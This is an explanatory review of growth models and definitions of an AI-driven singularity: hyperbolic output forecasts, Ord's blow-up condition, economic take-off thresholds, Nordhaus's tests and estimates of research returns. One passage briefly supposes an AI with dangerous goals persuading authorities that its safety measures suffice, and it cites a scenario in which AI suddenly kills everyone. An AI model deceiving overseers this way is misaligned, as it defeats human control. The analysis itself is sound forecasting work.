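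Output could still follow a hyperbola after population has stopped doing so. Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a growth model to gross world product, the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year. His series runs from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, his figure for 4 million people living at subsistence level, to $73.6 trillion in 2019 (both in 1990 dollars). He added randomness to the growth equation to allow for shocks such as the Black Death, and hoped this would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable.

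When started from 10,000 BCE, the fitted model reaches infinity in a median year of 1527, but actual growth did not. When started from 2019, the model reaches infinity in a median year of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side, and the chance of never reaching infinity is 1 in 10^69. That probability includes the randomness in the model and the uncertainty about its fitted parameters, but not the chance that the growth law is wrong or has stopped applying.

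Some evidence suggests that the law isn't quite right. Roodman checked each data point against a forecast that used only the earlier ones. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than at least 90% of the simulated outcomes, so the model underpredicted how abruptly the industrial revolution would raise growth. The four points from 1990 onwards were all on the low side of the forecasts. In the technical version of the work, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, Roodman (2026) contrasts his result with the more conventional expectation that world economic growth might settle at 2.5% a year or less as population growth slows and more countries approach the technological frontier.

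### Machines that speed up their own development

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a feedback loop that runs through machines, whereas the loops in Kremer's and Roodman's models run through people. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) retells his argument. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years while people do the research, and that AI then takes over all of it. The first doubling still takes two years, but the AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second takes one year and the third half a year. As in Chalmers's series of machines designing their successors, growth reaches infinity in a finite time, here four years.

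This growth stops being realistic before it reaches infinity. After twenty doublings, computers are about a million times as fast as at the start, and their speed is due to become infinite in two minutes. The next doubling has to take one minute, so people or machines would have to design, manufacture and install a new generation of chips in that time.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speeds don't have to double each time. If the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times and the fourth 16 times, the waiting times are 2 years, then 2/4, 2/9, 2/16 and so on, which add up to about 3.3 years. If the generations are only 2, 3 and 4 times as fast as the first, the waits after the first are 2/2, 2/3 and 2/4 years. These also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total grows without limit. It takes more than 12,000 generations to reach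 year 20, and there is no date at which speed becomes infinite.

### Faster than exponential, but never infinite

To find what produces the infinity, Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, replaced the power law with a general rule in which A grows at a rate f(A). The time to infinity is then the integral of 1/f(A) from A's starting value to infinity. If this integral is finite, which Ord calls the blow-up condition, A reaches infinity on a definite date. He adds that f(A) must stay above zero throughout, since otherwise growth would stall.

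Some rules produce superexponential growth without meeting the blow-up condition. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each one becomes slightly more productive as the total rises because they learn from one another. If this benefit is proportional to the logarithm of A, the total grows at a rate proportional to A × log(A). The percentage growth rate rises without limit, but A is still finite at every date. The number of digits in A grows exponentially. If A grew from three digits to six in the first decade, it would have twelve digits after the second and twenty-four after the third.

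Kurzweil, who popularised the word "singularity", preferred this kind of growth because it avoided infinity. In a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec, which Ord cites, he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge, so he thought a singularity in the exact sense was unlikely.

In continuous equations like these, only a narrow range of rules makes A grow faster than exponentially without reaching infinity at a fixed date. Even a growth rate of A × log(A)² is enough to reach infinity. But AI systems don't improve continuously, because developers have to design, train and test each new system before it can help with the next.

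An example Roodman used to explain why growth accelerates also shows how much this matters. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. In each generation, investment raises every input by the amount of the economy's current output, so the inputs go from 1 to 2 to 6 to 42. Output is the square of the inputs, because more workers and factories multiply the benefit of better technology, so it goes from 1 to 4 to 36 to 1,764. Output stays finite however many generations pass, but if the same rule worked continuously, output would reach infinity after exactly one generation.

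Ord proved a general result about growth in steps. He calls the time that one round of improvement takes the generation time. A quantity that grows in rounds reaches infinity on a finite date if, and only if:

- the generation times add up to a finite total, and
- the improvements add up without limit.

The proof has two cases. If only a finite number of rounds finish before some date, and each adds a finite amount, the quantity is still finite on that date. If infinitely many rounds finish before that date, and their total exceeds every finite number, the quantity passes every finite level before that date.

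However much each generation improves A, A can't reach infinity at a fixed date if generation times shrink too slowly. Ord imagines a loop in which the generations take 1 year, 1/2 a year, 1/3 of a year and so on, while A multiplies by 2^A each time. Starting from 1, A would be 2 after one generation, 8 after two and 2,048 after three, and the next value would have over 600 digits. A still never reaches infinity, because the generation times add up to an infinite number of years. In his second example, generation n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. Infinitely many generations then fit into about 101 years, and A reaches infinity by the end of that period, even though each generation adds less than the one before.

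If generation times have any minimum, even a few seconds, a singularity is impossible. Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion in models where a new system takes a fixed time to deploy. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops, such as improving the software tools around a model, might take only seconds, but they affect a small part of what makes AI better at research. Training a better model takes months, and developing a new way of making chips can take decades. Ord therefore finds it plausible that growth would accelerate as AI took over the research, then settle into a much faster exponential, then level off.

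In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones distinguish two types of growth explosion. In a type I explosion, growth rates rise without limit but output is finite at every date. In a type II explosion, output becomes infinite in a finite time.

An economy in which machines do all the work could have a type I explosion. Suppose each unit of capital produces a quarter of a unit of output a year, the economy invests a fifth of its output, and capital never wears out. Capital then grows by 5% a year. If better technology doubles the productivity of capital every 35 years, capital will grow by 10% a year after 35 years and by 20% after 70. The growth rate has no upper limit, but output is finite in every year. A type II explosion requires growth to feed back into technology strongly enough to meet the blow-up condition.

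Von Foerster's formula is type II, and Ord's A × log(A) is type I. A minimum generation time rules out type II. Type I is still possible if the percentage improvement per round keeps rising without limit. If the percentage stays the same, growth is ordinary exponential growth in the long run.

The difference matters to forecasters because only a type II explosion reaches infinity at a particular date. To forecast a type I explosion, someone has to choose a threshold, such as growth of 20% a year, and estimate when the economy will cross it. Rising growth rates don't show which type is under way. Ord points out that growth of 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would never reach a singularity if the pattern continued, though it might look like the approach to one.

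### What such a model forecasts

People who build these models don't generally believe that growth will become infinite. Ord isn't sure that anyone in the field does. Roodman takes the infinity as a sign that a model is being used outside the conditions in which it is accurate. This is reasonable, since the formula for the speed of water circling a drain also gives infinity at the centre, but works well until very close to it.

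The date can be informative even if the quantity never reaches infinity. With an exponent of 2, a quantity reaches 100 times its starting level when 1% of the time to infinity remains. In the 50-year example, that is six months before the predicted date, and the quantity reaches 1,000 times its starting level eighteen days before it. Unless growth hits a limit early, the height of that limit hardly affects when the fastest growth happens.

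But if infinity isn't the prediction, the model's real forecasts are for the years before 2047, and 2047 itself isn't the date of any event. Roodman reports that a smooth curve through his data reaches $500 trillion in 2037 and $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046. Between those two points, growth in any year is roughly 1.8 divided by the number of years left until 2047. The same rule gives about 6% for 2019 and 8.5% for 2026, but the world economy has been growing at roughly 3% a year.

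This counts against the model, but a few slow years can't refute it, because it allows for random shocks. Roodman also notes that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation. That might happen again, but anyone who relies on it should say in advance how long the slowdown can last. For instance, a modeller might promise to abandon the curve if world output in 2037 is below $200 trillion. Without such a commitment, they can always refit the curve and get a later date. *End of the world in 2026?* invites readers to try this with the population formula, which also fits reasonably well if the exponent is changed from 0.99 to 1.17 and the date to about 2100.

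The modeller should also say where the equation stops applying. "The model will break down before 2047" is compatible with a boom, a collapse or a long stagnation. When Roodman added natural resources that the economy could use up, the simulated explosion turned into a crash. He concludes that the world economy may be unstable and that the range of possible futures is wide. That may well be true, but it is a much weaker claim than a date and would be very hard to disprove.

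A model that describes a mechanism can be tested sooner, because researchers can check each link in the loop. Kremer's loop needed better technology to produce more people, and population growth stopped rising when that link failed. In a loop where AI improves AI, the link to watch is the generation time. If it stopped falling at, for example, three months, Ord's theorem would rule out a singularity, however steep the curve had looked until then, but not very rapid progress. Ord notes that if AI merely made research ten times as fast, each year would bring as much progress as a decade at the human pace.

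## Definitions by economic growth

Growth modellers can forecast runaway growth without predicting infinite output by picking a growth rate far outside modern experience and asking whether, or when, the world economy will reach it. On Roodman's curve, for example, output grows by about 18% a year in 2037, and anyone could check that figure against published statistics.

### Three thresholds

Davidson asked how likely "explosive growth" is by 2100, defining it as growth in gross world product of more than 30% a year, about ten times the average since 1900. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) describes a debate between Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US output over ten years, and others who think world growth above 30% a year is plausible. Ten years of growth at 30% would make output almost fourteen times as large, so it would be easy to tell who had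 been closer.

Davidson wrote his report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon "transformative AI" might arrive. His colleague Cotra used this term for software that would change the world at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. Growth in world output rose from about 0.1% a year before 1700 to about 1% after 1850, so she translated the idea into a tenfold increase in the growth rate. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year, which puts her threshold at 20–30% a year. She estimated about an 80% chance that transformative AI would arrive by 2100.

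Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used growth to define the speed of take-off rather than its date. In a February 2018 blog post, he defined slow take-off as a future in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. An eight-year doubling would similarly come before a two-year doubling. If the four-year doubling doesn't come first, take-off is fast. Christiano thought growth was a good indicator of AI's other effects, including military advantages. He expected AI that could raise growth to 50% a year to arrive before AI that could raise it to 100%, probably years earlier.

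The table converts these thresholds into the same units.

| Threshold | Growth per year | Time for output to double | Size after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roughly today's growth | 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| Christiano: eight-year doubling | 9.1% | 8 years | 238 |
| Christiano: four-year doubling | 18.9% | 4 years | 566 |
| Cotra: lower end | 20% | 3.8 years | 619 |
| Davidson, and Cotra's upper end | 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
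| Christiano: one-year doubling | 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

Christiano's definition is precise, but very similar histories can fall on either side of it. Suppose world output grows by 4%, 6%, 15% and 40% in successive years and then doubles in the fifth. Output grows by a factor of only 1.77 over the first four years, so this is a fast take-off. If growth in the fourth year were 60% instead, the four-year factor would be 2.03 and the take-off would be slow. People living through either history would probably find it sudden.

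A forecasting question based on this definition also needs a rule, set beforehand, for scoring futures in which output never doubles within a year. Barnett's *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* uses "no takeoff" for the view that growth will never become very high, perhaps never above 30% a year. If growth peaked at 60%, it would pass that threshold, but output would still never double within a year.

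Barnett's comparison helps explain the appeal of growth rates. Bostrom measures take-off by the time between roughly human-level AI and AI vastly beyond humanity's combined intellect, so applying his measure requires recognising both. Yudkowsky's "hard" take-off means one system quickly outstrips the rest of the world's ability to control it. Hanson disagrees because he expects progress to be spread across many projects. Barnett puts quotation marks around "slow" when he labels Hanson's view, because Hanson also thinks AI could make the economy double within months, which could well be fast on Christiano's definition.

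Tobias Baumann suggests a different economic measure, how quickly autonomous AI systems' share of economic activity rises. This avoids having to say when AI reaches human level. But credit is hard to divide for work that people and AI do together, and if competition makes AI very cheap, AI companies' revenues will understate how much AI does.

Cotra's threshold is harder to check than Davidson's or Christiano's. Her definition assumes that people use the software everywhere it would be profitable, so a system could qualify as soon as a laboratory finished it, years before it affected economic output. That would make it a more timely milestone, but statisticians can't observe how fast the economy would grow with adoption that hasn't happened yet.

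### Precedents for a fast take-off

In *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* (2020), the research group AI Impacts checked whether history contains any fast take-offs in Christiano's sense, applying his ratio to doublings of any length. For each time world output doubled in n years, the group checked whether it had already doubled at least once over a period of 4n years or less.

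Before output doubled in a given period, it had almost always doubled in a period four times as long, with two apparent exceptions. Output doubled in the 1,000 years between 4000 and 3000 BC but had never before doubled in as little as 4,000 years. It also doubled between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture, with no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000 years. The 300 years after 1300 were nearly a third exception. Output doubled in that time but hadn't doubled in the previous 1,200 years, partly because it fell between 1100 and 1300. It had, however, doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200.

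By this standard, even the Industrial Revolution was slow, and a fast take-off would be the first in about 5,000 years. That history is weak evidence against a fast take-off, because the sample is small and estimates of prehistoric output are largely guesswork. AI Impacts considers the older exception less clear for this reason.

### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He then built a growth model to work out which other changes would be signs that an economy was approaching that threshold.

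The crucial number in his model is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers switch between two things when their relative price changes. If computing gets cheaper every year and the elasticity is above 1, firms buy so much more computing that it takes up a growing share of their spending. If the elasticity is below 1, that share shrinks, and whatever computers can't replace holds back growth, however good they become.

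Nordhaus simulated an economy with a constant amount of labour, an elasticity of 1.25, and "information capital" (such as computers and software) that improves by 10% a year. As information capital gradually takes over production, labour stops limiting growth, and the economy uses its output to make more capital, which produces more output. The growth rate therefore keeps rising even though the pace of invention stays constant, and it becomes extremely high after about 70 years. This is a type I explosion, so dating it requires a threshold. Growth passes 20% a year at about the time capital's share of national income passes 80%.

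This gave him one test of consumer demand and six of production, all using data from the United States.

| What should be happening | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People spend a growing share of their money on the goods whose prices fall fastest | Over 1929–2012 the opposite was generally true, which slowed growth by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth accelerates | It averaged 1.3% a year over 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
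| Capital's share of income rises | It had risen by almost 0.5 percentage points a year since 2000 | Positive, but 80% is due only in about 2100 |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, at an increasing rate | Their relative price fell by 1.4% a year in 1960–1990, 1.5% in the 1990s and 0.5% in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| The stock of capital rises rapidly relative to output | It fell by 0.5%, 1.2% and 0.2% a year over the same periods | Negative |
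| Information capital becomes a larger part of all capital | Intellectual property, including software, rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012, but information-processing equipment fell from 4.5% to 3.7% after 1990 | Positive, but more than 100 years away |
| Wage growth accelerates | Wages rose by 1.8% a year in 1960–1990, 2.0% in the 1990s and 1.1% in 2000–2013 | Negative |

"Productivity" here means multifactor productivity, the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital doesn't explain. Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. He later revised the list and published the paper in a journal as *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2021). The revised list drops wages and the price of capital goods, and adds a direct estimate of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. In a revised draft, he found that this elasticity was close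 to 1, but the data couldn't show whether it was above or below 1, which determines whether his model explodes.

Hanson, in *Failed Singularity Model*, emphasised that four of the model's six predictions about production had the wrong sign. That counts against the claim that a singularity of this kind was already under way, but it is weaker evidence about the rest of the century, because the dates for the two positive tests were extrapolated from a few decades of data. In the comments on the link post *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one participant thought such economic arguments might put the chance of a singularity by 2100 below 50%, but still left a meaningful chance of one soon. They also noted that Nordhaus had used a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with stronger assumptions than Roodman's.

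The tests are still useful because some of the signs should appear before growth takes off. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews several kinds of growth model and reaches a similar conclusion. If machines could do all the work of production, including making more machines, growth would rise dramatically and the share of income going to workers would fall. But a falling labour share isn't enough to show that AI is the cause. Nordhaus warned that housing and measurement errors might explain much of the rise in capital's share.

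### Readings from 2025 and 2026

Nordhaus published his data and code, so other economists can rerun his tests. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* comes closest to doing so continually, starting from his six revised indicators. The lab has rules for judging whether each indicator shows evidence of take-off and how strong that evidence is, and it records the results over time. This makes it harder to pick out whichever indicator looks exciting. The lab also warns that even if all its indicators were consistent with take-off, that would not prove explosive growth is coming.

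Productivity figures for 2025 don't show a clear acceleration. An Economist article, republished in The Nightly as *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption*, estimates that US productivity grew by about 1.9%, just below its long-run average of about 2%. But Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, cited in Fortune (2026), inferred that AI was already contributing a lot to productivity growth, because output in information and communication technology had risen in the third quarter while employment there fell.

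Both could be right, because an industry can become much more productive without changing the national average by much. Neither reading is close to 20% growth. The Economist's article also reports the economist Jason Furman's estimate that data centres and related investment accounted for roughly 90% of US growth in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the AI it runs never produces anything valuable, so a boom in AI spending could look like the start of an AI take-off in GDP figures.

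### When goods become nearly free

Economists have to use prices to add up the very different things that make up output, which causes trouble if AI makes some goods almost free. Suppose a fixed basket of goods costs $100, and AI makes half of it ten times cheaper. The basket now costs $55, so the same income buys 1.8 times as much. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper instead, the basket costs just over $50 and the same income buys 2.0 times as much. Those goods are a thousand times cheaper than in the first case, but output measured with this basket is only 10% higher.

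Statisticians can reduce the problem by updating the basket as people's spending changes. But if people spend a shrinking share of their money on the goods that AI makes cheap, those goods will count for less and less in measured growth. Nordhaus would reply that they should count for less, because electronics can't replace food, and an economy with unlimited computing but scarce food and housing hasn't escaped scarcity.

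Nordhaus was less worried than some technologists about benefits that GDP leaves out, such as free apps. Businesses bought 77% of information technology in 2002, and any resulting efficiency gains would appear in their own output. Consumers' purchases of information technology came to about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus supposed that statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 percentage points a year, and wrote that this would lower the national figure by only 0.025 points. His numbers give 0.25 points, about a fifth of average productivity growth. An error of that size matters to economists looking for a small acceleration, but not to those looking for 20% growth.

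Nordhaus also argued that older inventions, such as indoor plumbing and antibiotics, brought huge benefits that GDP never counted. Counting such benefits in full soon leads to absurd results. Water, for example, would have infinite value because people would die without it. So output is a reasonable measure of economic growth, but it can be a poor measure of how powerful AI has become.

### Gradual progress that looks sudden

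*A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* makes a different objection to Christiano's definition, which is that gradual development could count as a fast take-off. AI's contribution to the economy could grow steadily for years but be too small to notice in the total until AI was about to overtake the rest of the economy.

A defender of the definition answered with an arithmetic example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is what people produce plus what AI produces. In the table, people's output stays at 100, while AI's output either triples or quadruples every year.

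| Year | Total output if AI's output triples | Growth | Total output if AI's output quadruples | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | | 100 | |
| 1 | 104 | 2% | 101 | 1% |
| 2 | 111 | 7% | 103 | 2% |
| 3 | 133 | 20% | 113 | 9% |
| 4 | 200 | 50% | 150 | 33% |
| 5 | 400 | 100% | 300 | 100% |

If AI's output triples each year, total output almost doubles over the first four years, and a little growth in people's output would complete the doubling, so the take-off is slow. If AI's output quadruples each year, total output rises by only half over the first four years and then doubles in the next year, so the take-off is fast. In this model, the boundary between slow and fast is close to a tripling each year.

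The defender thought that AI's economic output was already growing faster than that, but expected several things to slow it down. People and AI may produce more together than the sum of what each could alone, which would raise output earlier. Factories and computers also take time to build. But AI systems might work mostly on AI research, and progress could then accelerate while they were still a small part of the economy. The defender had raised the probability of fast take-off from 30% to 40–50%, with most of that probability in worlds close to the boundary between fast and slow. So a large change in the probability of "fast take-off" may reflect only a small change in what someone expects.

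### Decisive events before output moves

The most serious doubt about growth thresholds is that they might be reached too late. Kokotajlo, who was corresponding author on AI Impacts' study of precedents, argues that people who worry about AI should care most about the point of no return, when humanity loses most of its ability to reduce the risk. Faster growth and the point of no return would both result from more capable AI, but they might require different capabilities and take different lengths of time to follow. He sees no reason to expect them at the same time.

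For example, accelerating the whole economy may require AI that is cheaper than ordinary workers, as well as new factories and robots. An AI that costs a million dollars a day would be far too expensive for that, but a political faction trying to gain power might still pay for it. An AI system with dangerous goals might not need to seize power at first, but only to persuade the authorities that its safety measures work and that the people calling for more are paranoid.

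Kokotajlo's historical example is European colonialism. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. One reply was that world totals don't show what was happening in the leading countries. Britain's population, for instance, grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 1500 and by 0.39% a year over the next two centuries, both fast by the standards of the time. Kokotajlo agreed that the example supported his argument less than he had thought and that output in the most advanced countries would be a better measure than world output.

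Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. He thought companies would develop AI products much faster than earlier products, so that each generation of AI could affect the economy before a much better one replaced it. In Yudkowsky's main scenario, by contrast, the economy grows by about 5% a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. Output would never double in four years or in one year, so Christiano's definition couldn't classify the take-off that Yudkowsky fears most.

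Kokotajlo would rather define slow take-off by what happens before the point of no return. He asks whether smaller AI failures give warning, whether many people become worried, whether the leading AI systems differ from one another, whether several projects share the lead, and whether the world has already become strange. He admits this is imprecise, but prefers it to an exact definition of something less important. Forecasts based on this definition would be hard to score, since two people could easily disagree about how strange the world had become.

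How much the delay matters depends on what someone wants to know. In the example where AI's output triples, growth first looks extraordinary in year 3, when it reaches 20%. AI is then producing a third as much as people do, and it may be producing half as much by the time statisticians publish the figure. An economist studying living standards could wait for the official estimate. Anyone hoping to prevent a loss of control would want a sign that appears while AI is changing the work of AI laboratories but has barely affected the rest of the economy.

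## Definitions by the strength of the research feedback loop

Faster AI research could be an earlier sign of a singularity than economic growth. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) argue in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that preliminary evidence suggests such an explosion is possible. The paper's 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic.

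"Years of advances in months" is still a loose definition, because nobody has agreed how to count a year's worth of advances. Modellers therefore ask the narrower question of whether a number called r is above 1 once AI does all the AI research. This number, the returns to research effort, compares how much research achieves with how quickly further progress gets harder. Chan and colleagues concentrate on progress in software, meaning the algorithms, data and code behind AI. Developers can use better software almost immediately, whereas better chips can take years to manufacture and install, so the question assumes that the stock of chips stays the same.

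### Where r comes from

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces ideas. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)

where A is software quality, E is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, mentions some easy gains that AI researchers have already used up, such as removing duplicated text from the web pages that models learn from.

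Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of software quality:

growth rate = δ × E^λ / A^β

While people do the research, E rises only when laboratories hire. To keep software improving at a steady percentage rate, they have to hire fast enough for E^λ to keep up with A^β. That means λ times the growth rate of labour must equal β times the growth rate of software quality, so

r = λ/β = growth rate of software quality / growth rate of research labour

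For example, if software efficiency triples every year while the number of researchers doubles, r is log 3 / log 2, or about 1.6.

Now suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of labour is then the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency of the software, as Ord explains. If a data centre can run a million AI researchers and somebody halves the computing that each one needs, it can run two million. Replacing E with C × A gives

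growth rate = δ × C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With a fixed stock of chips, only A changes. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, because better software then raises the growth rate, and slows if λ is smaller. Since r is λ/β, acceleration requires r above 1. This is equivalent to an exponent above 1 in the earlier equation for hyperbolic growth, where the exponent is now 1 + λ − β.

The automated workforce could do the work of about 20 million human researchers from the start, though the true number could be ten times higher or lower. This figure follows from estimates by Chan and colleagues that OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and that an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a human researcher one working day. It also assumes that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than present systems.

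### From r to a date

Chan and colleagues use central values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so r is about 1.39. They start with software efficiency doubling every 4.5 months. Each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. The doublings take 4.5, 3.4, 2.6 months and so on, and their total approaches 19 months, or about 17 under the other meaning of "doubling time" given earlier.

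In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate is inversely proportional to the time left before it becomes infinite, so it reaches ten times its starting level when nine-tenths of the time has passed. This happens after 15 or 17 months, depending on the meaning of "doubling time". Chan and colleagues get about 17 months by adding up nine doublings, which they describe as about 1.5 years. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. If growth becomes infinite after 19 months, the pace would rise from 10 to 100 times its starting level in the following seven weeks.

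The date is very sensitive to r. The table keeps β at 1 and the first doubling at 4.5 months, and leaves out every other obstacle.

| r | Time until progress is ten times as fast | How much software has improved by then |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Never | |
| 1.07 | 7 years | 200-trillion-fold |
| 1.2 | 31 months | 100,000-fold |
| 1.39 | 17 months | 370-fold |
| 1.89 | 9 months | 13-fold |
| 3.21 | 5 months | 3-fold |

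Chan and colleagues note that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical and computational limits. If r is only 1.07, software would probably reach those limits long before it had improved 200-trillion-fold, so r could be above 1 without causing what most people would call an explosion. Uncertainty near the threshold can also make an average date meaningless, because Li and colleagues prove that if r might be arbitrarily close to 1, the average waiting time can be infinite even when an explosion is certain to come eventually.

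Two forecasters can agree on r and still expect different dates, because r is the ratio of λ to β, while the speed depends on the difference between them. With λ at 1 and β at 0.72, r is still 1.39, but progress takes 23 months to become ten times as fast. The lower λ matters because Ord assumes λ is at most 1, since extra researchers get in each other's way. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the workforce makes research 2.6 times as fast.

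An r below 1 doesn't rule out very rapid progress either. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.625, so r is 0.8. If AI takes over research and makes the workforce 100 times as large overnight, progress immediately becomes ten times as fast, then loses about 8% of its pace with each doubling of software quality. Software quality doubles about 14 times in the first year, compared with fewer than three times at the old pace. That is five years' progress in one year, even though progress is slowing. Whether r is above 1 determines whether progress keeps accelerating after the takeover, which is only part of what people want to know.

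### Estimating r from past research

Chan and colleagues took their central values from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, which Ho and Whitfill (2025) wrote for the research organisation Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill studied computer vision, reinforcement learning (in which systems learn by trial and error) and language models. They measured research effort by the number of papers in each subfield, using the OpenAlex catalogue. They then calculated which values of λ and β best fit both these counts and existing estimates of how quickly the software had improved.

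| Subfield | Central estimate of r | 90% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |

All three central estimates are above 1, but only the interval for language models excludes values below 1. Tadepalli cites Ege Erdil and colleagues' earlier estimate of 0.83 for computer chess.

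Because r already accounts for diminishing returns, these figures are the main evidence that diminishing returns alone wouldn't stop an intelligence explosion. The evidence isn't strong. Counting papers about language misses ideas that came from elsewhere, such as the "residual connections" in modern language models, which owe a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress for each subfield, so they had to assume the rate had been constant.

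A second estimate of r uses OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Each year, the company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff for one-third, these figures put r at about 0.95. But OpenAI also uses ideas from universities, where research effort has probably grown more slowly. Including university research would lower the growth of research effort and raise r.

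### Compute for experiments

The derivation of r treats AI research as pure thinking, but researchers also need computers to test their ideas. If the number of AI researchers doubles and the number of chips doesn't, each researcher can run only half as many experiments of a given size. Ho and Whitfill estimated that about two-thirds of research spending goes on compute, so with the chips fixed, adding researchers increases only the input that accounts for the remaining third. This would divide r by three, which would lower the estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63 and leave all the other central estimates below 1 as well.

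This calculation still assumes that more thinking can always partly make up for fewer experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how far it can by estimating the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers, the quantity Nordhaus used to study the wider economy. Their data covered OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The two inputs were substitutes in one version of their model, which would let an explosion continue, but strong complements in the other, so a shortage of compute would stop it.

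The answer depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If an idea that works in a small model also works in a huge one, a laboratory can test thousands of ideas on small models, using little computing power. If researchers can learn what works at the frontier only from experiments close to that scale, a larger AI workforce would spend most of its time waiting for computers. Chan and colleagues say the limited data would rule out a software-driven explosion if experiments must be near frontier scale, but that nobody yet knows whether they must be.

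One reply is that better software also lets experiments need less compute, and Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* suggests that this could progressively speed up experiments and training runs. Chan and colleagues object in a note that the bottleneck remains if efficiency improvements make the largest training runs more powerful by the same proportion and experiments have to keep up with them.

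Even if a bottleneck eventually limits software progress, progress might accelerate a great deal first. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* works through a formula in which compute and labour are mild complements. Under that formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast as today, but the growth rate would never become infinite.

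Data could be another constraint. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by having models learn from which of their own attempts succeed. A computer can also quickly check many results in AI research. In biology, by contrast, checking a model's answer may require waiting for a laboratory experiment.

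### Tasks that only people can do

Asking about r after full automation leaves out the period when AI can do only some of the work. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a column about their 2026 paper, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues consider partial automation across the whole economy, including software and hardware research. AI workers raise output, some of the output pays for more computers, and the computers run more AI workers. Growth becomes explosive if a dollar spent on running AI eventually returns more than a dollar.

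In their simplest model, AI needs to take over only 13% of tasks in every sector to reach this threshold. Automating 8% would double the long-run growth rate. Hardware research matters most because its returns have diminished much less. Automating a task there does about ten times as much to bring about explosive growth as automating one in ordinary production. In one rough calculation, fully automated software research and a little automation elsewhere lead to a singularity within six years.

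But the 13% figure depends on the assumption that more work on automated tasks can always partly compensate for a shortage of work on others. If AI did 13% of equally important tasks and its work on them increased a millionfold, total output would be about six times as large, and further increases could raise it without limit. A real factory with unlimited designs but no one to install the machines would produce nothing extra.

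The economists Charles Jones and C. Tonetti study such bottlenecks in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a 2026 working paper. As AI labour becomes abundant, the remaining human tasks increasingly limit output, so each additional AI worker adds less and the growth spurt trails off. Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important, but reply that explosive growth is still possible if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. A forecaster therefore has to measure the speed of automation as well as the share of tasks that AI can already do.

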